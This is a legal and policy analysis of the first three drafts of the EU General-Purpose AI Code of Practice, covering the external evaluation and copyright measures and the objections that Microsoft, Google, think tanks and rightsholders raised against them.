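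The best defence of the recital is that it sets a condition for selling in Europe and does not change copyright law in California. Product rules often work this way, and they usually apply even to goods made abroad. A court might or might not accept the analogy. If it didn't, the problem would be in the Act, and redrafting the Code would not have solved it.

### Discrimination and the definition of systemic risk

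The chairs also had to decide which risks a provider must assess. Google wanted to include only risks that a provider can effectively mitigate in the model itself. This might have excluded discrimination, which depends heavily on how people use a model.

Under the definition in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
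- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into many products.

Protection from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so large-scale discrimination easily fits the second feature. It can also fit the third. If thousands of employers screen job applicants with products built on the same model, a bias in that model could affect hiring at all of them. Recital 110 strongly suggests that lawmakers had discrimination in mind, because its list of risks includes the ways models "can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination". The recital attributes this list to "international approaches", a phrase Article 56 also uses in its instruction for drawing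 up codes.

It isn't obvious that discrimination has the first feature, being specific to high-impact capabilities, because small and old models discriminate too. One possible answer is that people give more capable models more decisions to make. Recital 110 supports this, because it treats systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. It is a better answer than saying that capability only determines which models belong in the top class, and that their providers must then assess every serious risk to health, safety, rights and society. That reading fits the text poorly, because the definition of systemic risk itself includes the word "specific".

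Legal scholarship suggests that the Act left the chairs a good deal of freedom in drafting the Code. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it, and leaves a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". *It's complicated* (2025), a study of algorithmic fairness and discrimination law under the Act, finds that the rules for general-purpose models are less specific than the Act's other rules.

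The chairs had a legal basis for including large-scale discrimination in the drafts, though one can argue that the Act did not oblige them to.

By March 2025, the more prominent complaint was that the third draft did too little, because it made the assessment of some risks voluntary. Fortune (2025) reported on a letter in which lawmakers who had worked on the Act told the Commission that this misrepresented mandatory duties, including testing for wide-scale discrimination and disinformation. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), from a group of organisations, objected to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights and of risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The second draft had drawn a similar complaint. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators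 on the Act, had "serious concerns" about how the draft handled transparency on training data.

The lawmakers' letter isn't conclusive either, because negotiators' memories of what they agreed are weaker evidence than the text they adopted. The same applies to Google's account of the negotiations. A draft can also require more than the Act does on external evaluation and less on discrimination, so there is no single answer to whether the drafts went beyond the Act.

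### Duties on models and duties on systems

Microsoft argued more broadly that the chairs had confused models with the systems built on them, which the Act regulates separately. It wanted the Code to cover only what a provider can assess in the model.

The AI Act does not strictly separate a model from its use. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market, or its "use", so a provider that ignored all foreseeable uses of its model would struggle to comply. Recital 110 lists access to tools and methods of release among the factors that influence systemic risk, and neither is a property of the model alone. Article 56 also directs drafters to consider how risks may emerge "along the AI value chain", which includes the companies that build on a model.

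Microsoft had a stronger case for resisting responsibility for particular products. Those who build or use high-risk systems have their own duties under the Act, and they know things a model provider usually doesn't. Parliament's 2023 position, for example, would have required the organisation using a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights in the "specific context of use", including which groups it was likely to affect. OpenAI or Google could hardly make that assessment for every employer with a recruitment tool.

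So this objection is partly right. The Code could ask providers to consider how people are likely to use a model and to test it under realistic conditions, but asking them to evaluate other companies' products would go further than Article 55. Microsoft also wanted the Code to encourage providers to consider harmful manipulation instead of requiring them to assess it, partly because the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. But that ban doesn't rule out a required assessment, because lawmakers can ban a practice and also require the makers of the underlying technology to assess its risk.

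### Whether an optional code can exceed the law

The simplest reply to all these objections is that nobody has to sign the Code. Caroli and Uuk stress that the binding rules are in Articles 53 and 55, and that a provider can comply with them in another way. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting.) On this view, a measure cannot break the law by being too demanding, because providers are free not to sign.

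The reply is less convincing because the Code's defenders describe consequences that, if they are right, would make it hard for a company to refuse to sign. Caroli and Uuk write that threatening not to sign will ultimately harm a company because it erodes trust with regulators. Nemitz, a former Commission director who teaches law, and Oueslati write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a company that uses its own methods instead must show that they are equally effective, which takes extensive effort. They also expect American judges to treat a refusal as evidence of negligence if a model causes harm.

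Part of the pressure comes from the Act itself, which requires providers outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The extra work this involves does not turn the Code into law. But "adequate" is a different standard from "equally effective". Requiring a company to match the Code measure for measure, rather than show that its methods are adequate to meet Article 55, would replace the Act's standard with the Code's.

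A provider might test its model thoroughly in-house but refuse to sign because the Code requires outside evaluators. The AI Office can ask it to prove that the tests were good enough, and may ask it many more questions than it would ask a signatory. The Act is meant to work this way. But if the AI Office found the provider in breach solely because no outsider had taken part, it would be enforcing a duty that lawmakers had not written. An optional code can exceed the law in practice only if the regulator treats the code's extra measures as the minimum for everyone.

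The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that harmonised standards form "part of EU law" even though companies may comply in other ways. Ebers expected it to take the same view of the Code, in which case the chairs would need a legal basis for each measure, optional or not. The comparison has some force, but Ebers overstated the Code's legal effect by writing that adherence would bring a presumption of conformity. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act reserve that presumption for harmonised standards.

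Ebers also argued on constitutional grounds that the Commission could not lawfully use an implementing act to approve a code that added duties to the Act, because such acts may not amend or supplement legislation. This objection would have been strong if the Commission had tried to give the Code general validity across the EU. Instead, the Commission took a less formal route and published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the final Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The opinion doesn't resolve the companies' complaint, because a code can cover everything in the two articles and still contain additional requirements.

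Gustavo Gil Gasiola took a more favourable view in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Gasiola called external evaluation a controversial provision but welcomed the final Code as a straightforward way to start complying with vague obligations. Gasiola also thought the Code could become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies refused to sign. Ebers had predicted a similar influence and thought the Commission should therefore scrutinise the text more closely.

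Separating core compliance measures from more ambitious good practice, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposes, would have been a fairly easy way to reduce the problem. Under that proposal, the Commission would state clearly that the good-practice measures would not trigger enforcement beyond the Act's basic obligations. The drafters could have classed external evaluation of every model with systemic risk as good practice. This would have met much of the legal objection, though companies worried about cost or trade secrets would still have had reasons to oppose it.

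## External evaluation in the first three drafts

The chairs wrote three different rules on external evaluation between November 2024 and March 2025. The first draft had a broad but vague duty, and the second gave providers wide exemptions. The third narrowed most of these exemptions and added much more detail on what evaluators should receive. All three drafts treated testing before a model's release separately from research on it afterwards.

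### A broad duty in the first draft

Under Measure 17 of the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The testing was meant to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. The experts could test the model themselves, check the provider's evidence, or review its Safety and Security Framework.

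Unlike the later versions, Measure 17 had no list of exemptions, but the general commitment applied only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers" (the most serious levels of risk), and the draft did not define how much testing was "sufficient". The preamble to the draft's safety measures also suggested that providers needed to do less if a new model would probably have the same capabilities as models that companies had already deployed safely. Later drafts turned this idea into an exemption.

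The chairs knew the measure was unfinished and printed questions to participants beneath it. They asked when outside assessment before release might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". So they acknowledged one of the companies' main practical objections from the start.

### Exemptions in the second draft

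In comments on the first draft, some participants asked for stricter requirements and others wanted external evaluation to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular worried that there were too few evaluators, that outside assessment could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might become a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company needed an outsider's permission to release a model. The last fear had some basis, because the first draft had asked providers to state in their frameworks when their decisions to release a model would "require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office.

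The chairs responded with a narrower rule. Under Measure 16.1 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider needed qualified external assessors for a particular systemic risk in either of two situations:

- It could not provide sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk compared with models with systemic risk already on the EU market.
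- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk effectively itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

A provider therefore needed outside help if either its model was riskier than those on the market or it lacked the necessary expertise. The rule applied to each risk separately, so a company might need outsiders to assess the risk of cyberattacks but not the risk of biological weapons.

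This rule's weakness was that providers decided for themselves whether it applied to them, and "sufficient evidence" could mean many things. Providers could cite similarity to a model already on the market as evidence. The draft counted two models as similar if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect them to have very similar risks, which is hard to establish without a survey. A provider in doubt could choose to ask the AI Office, and it had to explain its conclusion in its Model Report, a document for the AI Office on each model's risks.

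A provider that needed assessors but couldn't find any, after searching in good faith, could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

To calm fears of a pre-approval regime, the chairs also let providers release a model even if they disagreed with their assessors' findings. Providers had to take the findings into account and record any disagreement in the Model Report. The report was due only at release, so the AI Office might not see the findings before then. Assessors did not have to be based in the EU, so providers could use foreign government evaluators.

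### All identified risks in the third draft

Measure II.11.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required a provider, before releasing a model, to have independent external assessors examine every systemic risk it had identified, unless the model as a whole qualified for an exemption. This requirement no longer depended on the provider's own expertise.

One exemption covered "safely derived" models. Companies often make smaller or cheaper versions of a model, for example by training a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation) or by storing the model's values less precisely (quantisation). A provider could skip external assessment for such a version if it came directly from a safe original, scored no higher than the original on tests of general capability, and included no changes likely to add dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards. The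 chairs worried that a broader definition would create a "big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback on this one.

The other exemption was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" another model with systemic risk. The older model had to be on the market, have no known material flaws in safety or security, and either have gone through the Code's risk assessment or have been on the market before 2 May 2025. The provider also had to know enough about the older model's design, capabilities and safeguards to compare the two. The new model could not raise any new risk scenarios, score higher on any relevant test, or have additional capabilities, and there could be no other reason to think it riskier.

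This was much more specific than the second draft's "sufficient evidence". To qualify for the exemption under the measure itself, a provider had to show that its model was at least as safe as a particular alternative. The summary of commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the exemption more loosely, as covering any model that "can be deemed sufficiently safe".

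The draft also set stricter consequences for failing to find an assessor. Providers had to use best efforts to find one, such as advertising publicly for at least two weeks. If they still found nobody, they had to account for the additional risk and uncertainty from the missing assessment when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. This could prevent a release in a borderline case, although the draft did not specify how much weight to give the uncertainty.

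The chairs also made some concessions to providers. The duty would begin on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's own duties, to give providers time to find assessors. Providers could reject an evaluator that would not agree to protect confidential information, even if this left them without an evaluator. The chairs also clarified that providers could choose their own evaluators and did not have to use the AI Office.

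That freedom to choose makes the assessor's independence more important. The second draft listed independence among the qualifications, with conflict-of-interest policies and contract terms to keep the results impartial. Measure II.11.1 still calls assessors "independent", but its list of qualifications covers only expertise and information security. It therefore offers less protection against a company choosing an evaluator that depends on it for business.

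### What evaluators would receive

External evaluation is of little use if evaluators can't test the model properly. For example, a model's safeguards might make it refuse to answer questions about making a pathogen, and an evaluator who couldn't switch them off might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

The first draft would have given internal and external evaluators "enough time, model access, and compute budget", subject to protections for intellectual property and business secrets. The second draft added engineering support. It also had providers prepare their evaluators before the final training run, so that testing could start promptly. External evaluators would be free to report their results independently, and providers could not retaliate by restricting evaluators' access.

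Measure II.4.11 of the third draft was far more detailed, and applied the same standards to internal and external teams:

- **Qualifications:** Several members of each team had to have relevant expertise. They could show this through research or engineering experience, by having designed an established evaluation of the risk, or through at least three years of applied work in a relevant field.
- **Access:** Where necessary, evaluators could train the model further, read its written reasoning, see the scores it gives to possible next words, and test it without safeguards. They might also get "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's inner workings, or "white-box" access, which includes the full model weights.
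- **Resources:** Providers would supply enough computing power for long and repeated tests, as well as staff and engineering support. They would also use best efforts to share information about training data and earlier assessments.
- **Time:** Evaluators would get time in proportion to the risk. The draft suggested that at least 20 working days could be enough for most risks and methods.

These terms were less demanding than they look. Providers had to give only the lowest level of access needed for rigorous testing, and had to decide case by case whether that meant grey-box or white-box access. The 20 days were given as an example rather than a minimum, though an evaluator offered three days could still have cited the figure to ask for more.

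Microsoft's complaint about formal credentials is fairly weak, because the draft mentioned a PhD only as one way to show relevant research experience. A security engineer with three years in the field could qualify without one. Microsoft's better argument was that nobody had yet developed standards for judging the quality of external assessors, so fixed criteria might exclude people with useful but unusual backgrounds.

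### Research after release

Few people objected to the first draft's measure on research after a model's release, which asked providers to "enable meaningful independent testing". The European Commission's second draft expanded this into a "safe harbour" for outside researchers. A company would not take legal or other action against researchers who tested its model in good faith and followed its rules, and it would give them "secure and non-restrictive access" to released models. The draft also proposed indicators for checking compliance, including access within 30 days of a formal request and permission to publish findings after 60 days' notice.

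In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to the phrase "non-restrictive" because developers normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules.

The chairs dropped the phrase in Measure II.11.2 of the third draft and clarified that access through an API, the online interface that lets software use a model, was sufficient. Providers could also set stricter entry criteria for more sensitive versions of a model.

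But the same measure gave researchers some new benefits. Providers would give free API credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks and offer access to model versions without certain safeguards. Providers could not store and analyse researchers' tests without permission. They could delay publication by at most 30 days, half the period in the second draft, unless disclosure would significantly increase systemic risk. However, the third draft had no performance indicators, so the proposed deadline for granting access disappeared.

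### Whether the third draft was weaker

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, wrote that day that the third draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" from those of the first. Marcus cited a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers as examples, but welcomed changes since the second draft that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude" from external assessment.

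The third draft's wording on external evaluation was mostly stricter than before. It required outside assessment of all identified risks unless the model qualified for an exemption, and it made the conditions for an exemption much tighter. A provider's failure to find assessors also counted against the model, whereas previously the provider only had to explain it.

Suppose a small company without much expertise builds a model very similar to an existing open-source one. Under the second draft, it would have needed external assessors for any risk it could not assess well itself. The third draft would exempt it from external assessment if the model met the test for similar safety. The company would still need qualified people to run the comparison and might have to hire them from outside, but the measure on external assessment would not require it to use outsiders.

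Marcus was comparing the first and third drafts as a whole. On external evaluation alone, it is harder to say which was stricter. The first draft covered more models on paper, but the third contained specific promises that the AI Office could check, so a company that wanted to do as little as possible might well have preferred the first.

The German think tank cep was more critical, warning in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the chairs had "severely restricted" external audits. Küsters, a cep researcher, added that the loopholes favoured dominant companies, which can carry out internal audits more easily. cep's claim about external audits is hard to reconcile with the change from the second draft to the third.

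The concern about dominant companies is more convincing, though mainly for a different reason. To claim similar safety, a provider had to know a lot about the model it was using for comparison. The draft treated providers as having this knowledge of their own models and of fully open-source ones. Google could therefore compare a new model with its predecessor, but a newcomer would have no earlier model of its own and would not know enough about Google's. Unless a suitable open-source model existed, the newcomer would need external assessors for a model that Google could have released without them.

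A model on the market before 2 May 2025 could also serve as the comparison even if no outsider had assessed it. An established company could have used one such model to exempt a series of later releases, as long as none was riskier than the original and nobody had found serious flaws in it.

### The companies' case and the replies

Apart from their legal argument about Recital 114, the companies had practical objections. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". Microsoft argued in its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, that evaluation science was at an early stage, that few outsiders had the expertise to assess systemic risks in models, and that there were no well-supported criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. On this view, mandatory assessments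 would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Google had also warned that external assessments could cause bottlenecks and expose intellectual property.

The shortage of assessors was a real problem, especially if several companies wanted to release models at about the same time. But the second and third drafts both exempted companies that had looked for a qualified assessor and failed to find one. A shortage is a good reason for this exemption, but a much weaker reason to make evaluation voluntary when a qualified assessor is available.

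*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position paper from the think tank interface, argues that the immaturity of the science also makes self-assessment less trustworthy. Testers have great discretion over the method, so a company that wants a favourable result has many ways to get one. This is a strong reply, because settled standards would make it harder for a company to choose easy tests.

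They support it by citing the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to check themselves. Enron and Wirecard are awkward examples because both had outside auditors, who approved their accounts for years. A better lesson from these two cases is that an outside assessor is not enough if it depends too much on its client, so the second draft's criteria for independence were worth keeping.

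Soder and Oueslati also point out that EU law already uses third parties to check medical devices and machines, and that the largest online platforms must undergo outside scrutiny every year even though the market for such assessments is young. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers can certify many lower-risk products themselves, but the Code's measures applied only to the AI Act's highest class of models.

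Security is a harder problem because white-box access includes the model's weights, and a thief who stole them from an evaluator could do as much damage as one who stole them from the developer. The third draft reduced this danger by limiting access to what the tests required and asking for stronger security when evaluators got more access. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that companies could trust them with sensitive information. Neither approach removes the danger, since each additional organisation with access is another target.

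Microsoft's alternative was a more flexible approach in which, for example, outside experts could contribute to tests that the company ran internally. This would protect weights and trade secrets better than giving outsiders direct access. The company would also control how the tests were run and which results the experts saw, so the approach would give less assurance to anyone who doubted the company's assessment.

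Soder and Oueslati argue that external assessments are cheap for companies that spend millions or billions on training. They add that smaller European companies would benefit because they depend on large developers' models but lack the bargaining power to demand independent test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly said that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of what developers spend on computing for training. Neither gives a figure for external assessment, but the general point is plausible. For a large developer, a delayed release would probably matter more than the evaluator's fee.

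### Two proposals for changing the third draft

Soder and Oueslati wanted to require third-party assessment by default and exempt a provider only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the confidence to enter the market, while the exemption would allow for the current shortage of assessors. They also wanted the EU and its member states to fund evaluators and expand government testing.

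A four-week search followed by 20 working days of testing would take about eight weeks. This need not delay a release by that long, because a provider could look for assessors while still training the model. The lack of an exemption for similar or derived models is a bigger problem. Taken literally, the proposal would require a new assessment for a compressed version of a model that outsiders had just tested, which would be a poor use of scarce evaluators. The third draft handled this case better.

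Microsoft proposed in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that external assessment be optional both before and after release. The Code would encourage it before release only if the model posed additional risk, the developer had too little internal expertise, and an assessor was available.

These conditions closely resemble those in the second draft, which required external assessment if the model posed additional risk or the provider lacked expertise, and excused providers who could not find an assessor. Microsoft replaced "or" with "and", and made external assessment a recommendation instead of a requirement.

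Elsewhere in the same paper, Microsoft asks the chairs to remove Measure II.11.1. The request appears in a passage about testing models as parts of products, so Microsoft may have meant Measure II.4.7, which covers that subject. The final Code still required external evaluation, with exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### One model under each rule

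A hypothetical company has an excellent evaluation team that includes experienced virologists. In December 2025 it wants to release a model that is somewhat better at helping users develop biological weapons than any model on the EU market. The model is otherwise no riskier than others, and qualified external assessors are available.

Under the first draft, the company would have to arrange "sufficient" independent testing before release. Its strong team would not exempt it, but it could argue that a short test was enough, and the AI Office would have little basis in the text to dispute this.

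The second draft would require external assessment of the biological risk, because the company could not show that its model added no risk. The virologists would not change that. For other risks, the company could rely on its own team if it had evidence that the model was no more dangerous than existing ones.

Under the third draft, better performance on a relevant test of biological capability would be enough to disqualify a model from the exemption for similarly safe models. The company would then need external assessment of every systemic risk it had identified. This seems excessive for risks that have not changed, and the second draft's risk-by-risk approach was more proportionate. The chairs could reply that a company may not notice when a more capable model has also become riskier in other ways.

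In both cases, the company could fairly raise the legal objection based on Recital 114, because neither draft would let it avoid external assessment by proving that its own tests of the biological risk were good enough.

Under Microsoft's amendment, the Code would not even encourage external assessment for a company with sufficient expertise of its own. This would apply regardless of whether the company's model was riskier than competing models or qualified assessors were available.

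The table adds two variations. In one, the company cannot find an assessor. In the other, a company with a weak team releases a model no riskier than those on the market, and assessors are available.

| Rule | Riskier model, strong team | Same model, no assessor found | Ordinary model, weak team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient" outside testing | Unclear | Outside testing, but perhaps very little |
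| Second draft | Required for the biological risk | Internal assessment and an explanation | Required for risks the team cannot assess |
| Third draft | Required for all identified risks | Missing assessment counts as added uncertainty | Exempt if the model passes the test for similar safety |
| Microsoft's amendment | Optional and not encouraged | Optional and not encouraged | Optional and not encouraged |
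| Default with a four-week search | Required | Exempt after the search | Required |

Companies that can build a model riskier than any on the market usually also have strong evaluation teams. Microsoft's amendment would therefore have let providers decide whether to seek external evaluation for most of the models where it would be most valuable.

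## Copyright measures in the first three drafts

In the third draft, the chairs loosened nearly all of the copyright measures, which applied to every provider, though they tightened most of the rules on external evaluation.

### The text and data mining exception

Training a model usually involves copying protected works on a very large scale. In the EU, a company needs the rightsholders' permission for this unless an exception to copyright covers it. AI developers rely mainly on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Text and data mining means using software to analyse large amounts of digital content, for example to find patterns in it. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, even commercially, on two conditions:

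- The works are "lawfully accessible".
- The rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine them. If there is a reservation, the company needs permission after all.

A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects.

The first condition, "lawfully accessible", is ambiguous. It could mean that the company reached the content by legal means, for example without breaking through a paywall. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, leaned towards this reading in its *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It could also mean that whoever put the content online had the right to do so. German authors, artists and publishers argued for this reading in a joint statement, Börsenverein's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme einer breiten Koalition von Urhebern, Künstlern und Rechteinhabern* (2025). The difference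 matters most for pirate websites, which are often open to everyone.

Some rightsholders also doubt that the exception covers the training of generative AI at all. The industry has continued to defend it. The German digital association Bitkom argued in *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026) that lawmakers should not reopen the exception or make companies ask permission for lawful data analysis. The chairs assumed in all three drafts that providers could use the exception.

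### Rights reservations and robots.txt

Rightsholders usually reserve their rights over works on the open web with a machine-readable notice, most commonly robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers. A newspaper might use it to allow a search engine's crawler but disallow one that collects training data. The file works only if the crawler's operator has programmed the crawler to follow it.

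Robots.txt was not designed for copyright and has several drawbacks when used for it. An owner who wants to stay visible in search engines has to know the name of each training crawler to exclude it, and may learn the name only after the crawler has visited. The file also applies to a whole website rather than to a particular work, so a photographer whose picture appears in an online magazine does not control the file that covers it, and that file has no effect once somebody copies the picture to another site. COMMUNIA added that robots.txt is of limited use for music and films, which mostly reach the public outside the open web.

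The German rightsholders pointed to two alternatives. TDMRep is a web protocol written specifically for reservations under Article 4. ISCC is an international standard that identifies the work itself, so that software can look up a rights declaration stored elsewhere.

### How the wording changed

The table compares the third draft with both earlier texts, because the second draft was stricter than the first on some points.

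| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Third against second | Third against first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Assurances from the seller, a plausibility check and, if needed, random samples | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers followed robots.txt | Softened | Softened |
| Lawful access | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" it | No circumventing of paywalls or similar barriers when crawling | Softened | Softened |
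| Robots.txt | Use only crawlers that follow it | Same | Same | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Other opt-outs | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts", in proportion to size | "Best efforts", for fewer protocols | Softened | Softened |
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable measures" to exclude pirated sources | "Reasonable and proportionate measures", for widely known commercial sites | "Reasonable efforts", for sites that European courts or authorities have recognised | Softened | Softened |
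| Memorised works | Encouraged to avoid memorisation | "Best efforts" to prevent it | "Reasonable efforts" against repeated infringing output | Softened | Strengthened |
| Customers' use | Encouraged to require safeguards by contract | Prohibit infringing uses | Same, except for open-source models | Softened | Safeguards dropped, prohibition added |
| Summary of copyright policy | No duty to publish | Publish | Encouraged to publish | Softened | Strengthened |
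| Details of crawlers and opt-outs | Publish | Publish | "Reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain them | Softened | Softened |
| Data sources and permissions | Show the AI Office on request | No such copyright measure | No such copyright measure | Unchanged | Dropped |

### The two measures Microsoft wanted to delete

Microsoft asked the chairs to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4 of the second draft, which covered acquired datasets and lawful access. Neither subject was new. The first draft had required providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset, but it gave little detail beyond encouraging them to ask how the seller had dealt with rights reservations.

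Under Measure 2.3, a provider buying a private dataset would try to obtain assurances about the data's copyright status, lawful access to it, and compliance with the limits of the text and data mining exceptions. The provider would then check whether the assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, which was especially likely for public datasets, it would assess the dataset from its description and a random sample, and did not have to check every work.

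Measure 2.4 required "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to any protected content that a provider mined. This was weaker than the first draft, under which providers would "ensure" lawful access.

Microsoft overstated the effect of both measures when it objected in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that they reversed the burden of proof. The draft left copyright law unaffected, so the Code could not change who has to prove what in a copyright lawsuit. But under the draft's performance indicators, providers would have kept records of the assurances they received, and all but small companies would also have documented their own assessments and the steps they took to ensure lawful access. A rightsholder who obtained these records might have used them as evidence in court, so Microsoft had an understandable reason to object. On the other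 hand, a regulator can hardly judge whether a company's copyright policy works without some evidence, which usually only the company has.

The chairs kept both measures in some form, but Microsoft got most of what it wanted. Measure I.2.4 of the third draft shortened the procedure for datasets, so that a provider without permission from the rightsholders would only have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that had collected the content followed robots.txt. Checking the seller's website or asking the seller could be enough. EANA, the association of European news agencies, complained that the draft had replaced "assurances" with a mere request for information.

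This was also narrower than the first draft, where due diligence could have included asking about piracy. But it was broader in that it covered data a provider obtained without a contract, such as a free download, and made asking about opt-outs a commitment instead of a suggestion.

The third draft replaced Measure 2.4 with a ban on circumventing "effective technological measures", such as paywalls, while crawling the web. Microsoft was not alone in opposing the old measure. According to COMMUNIA, rightsholders, providers and civil society organisations all questioned at a working group meeting whether it was compatible with the copyright directive. Rightsholders thought that requiring only "efforts" lowered their protection. Others thought that having to ensure lawful access proactively went further than the directive, which says only that works must be lawfully accessible. COMMUNIA wanted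 the Court of Justice to settle what "lawfully accessible" means, and welcomed the replacement.

### Opt-outs that providers called unworkable

Google warned in *AI Act Code of Practice*, its one-page paper for members of the Bundestag, that the Code would impose opt-outs that providers could not implement. It said these opt-outs and unclear checks on datasets would create a considerable risk of liability.

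The second draft firmly committed providers to following robots.txt, but for other machine-readable opt-outs they only had to make best efforts, in proportion to their size and in line with widely used industry standards. Google's objection still has some force, because the draft did not list the other methods, so a provider could not easily tell how many it had to look for.

The third draft responded by recognising fewer opt-out methods. Best efforts would cover protocols from a cross-industry standard-setting process. They would also cover state-of-the-art protocols that rightsholders had widely adopted, but only if these were "generally agreed" in EU-level talks that included AI providers. This gave providers some influence over which opt-outs counted, but not the veto that the Central and Eastern European industry groups later requested.

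The chairs treated robots.txt differently because they considered it the only technical solution in large-scale use and argued that the Code could require full compliance only with reservations based on an international standard. COMMUNIA replied in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the copyright directive requires reservations to be machine-readable but does not require them to be standardised. It proposed that providers make the same firm commitment to every standardised method, and had earlier suggested that the AI Office maintain a list of these methods.

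A list would also have answered much of Google's objection, because companies would have known what to look for. The first draft had a similar measure, Sub-Measure 4.4, under which the Commission could issue information about state-of-the-art solutions that providers "are expected to honour", after talks that larger signatories had to join if invited. The second draft dropped the plan for the Commission to issue this information and made participation in such talks voluntary.

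The chairs also relaxed the rule for companies that run search engines. In the first draft, these companies would take measures to ensure that opting out of AI training did not make a website harder to find. The second and third drafts only encouraged them to do so. Publishers that depend on search traffic could have a strong reason not to opt out if they feared losing readers, whatever the Code required of crawlers.

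### Piracy sites

Under the first draft, providers would take reasonable measures to keep their crawlers away from pirated sources, for example by excluding sites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. The second draft dropped the reference to the list and limited the duty to widely known sites that offered infringing content on a commercial scale and had no substantial legitimate uses.

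The third draft added the condition that a court or public authority in the EU or the European Economic Area must have recognised the site as a piracy site. An EU website would link to the official lists. This made the duty much easier to follow, since providers no longer had to judge which sites were "widely known", but it excluded any site that no authority had yet recognised.

The Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that AI companies could scrape all the pirate sites this commitment did not cover. Because there are so many of these sites and court cases take so long, it thought companies could gain access to essentially all books, films and music. The draft did not make such copying legal, but a company could have done it without breaking the commitment.

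The German rightsholders added that copyright owners cannot post a rights reservation on a pirate site that carries their work, so training on such sites also defeats the opt-out. They proposed an amendment that would have kept much of the clarity. It would have removed the commercial-scale condition and made official recognition one way to identify a piracy site rather than a requirement.

### Infringing output

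The drafts linked the risk that models reproduce protected works to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely instead of learning general patterns.

The first draft asked all but small companies to take "reasonable" measures to stop products built on their models from producing infringing output. It encouraged them to avoid overfitting, and to supply a model only to customers that promised to prevent output identical or recognisably similar to protected works. COMMUNIA feared that such promises would in practice require automatic filters, which might also block lawful uses such as parody and quotation.

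The second draft dropped the promise from customers but made the duty on training much stronger. Providers would make best efforts to prevent overfitting and would prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Some working group participants pointed out that a model may sometimes need to reproduce its training data closely to fulfil its purpose.

The third draft changed "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts" and covered only memorisation that leads a model to produce infringing output repeatedly. It no longer required providers of open-source models to prohibit infringing uses, because a licence with such a restriction would not qualify as open source. Providers still faced a firmer duty on how they trained their models than in the first draft.

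The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2025) thought this measure made sense and agreed that models should train only on lawfully accessible content. But it still considered the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright.

### Training outside the EU

Google's request to exclude any effect outside the EU had a limited result. The recitals of the first two drafts repeated the AI Act's statement that the copyright duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which training takes place. The copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* omits this phrase. The removal also fits Microsoft's request to base the Code on the Act's articles rather than its recitals.

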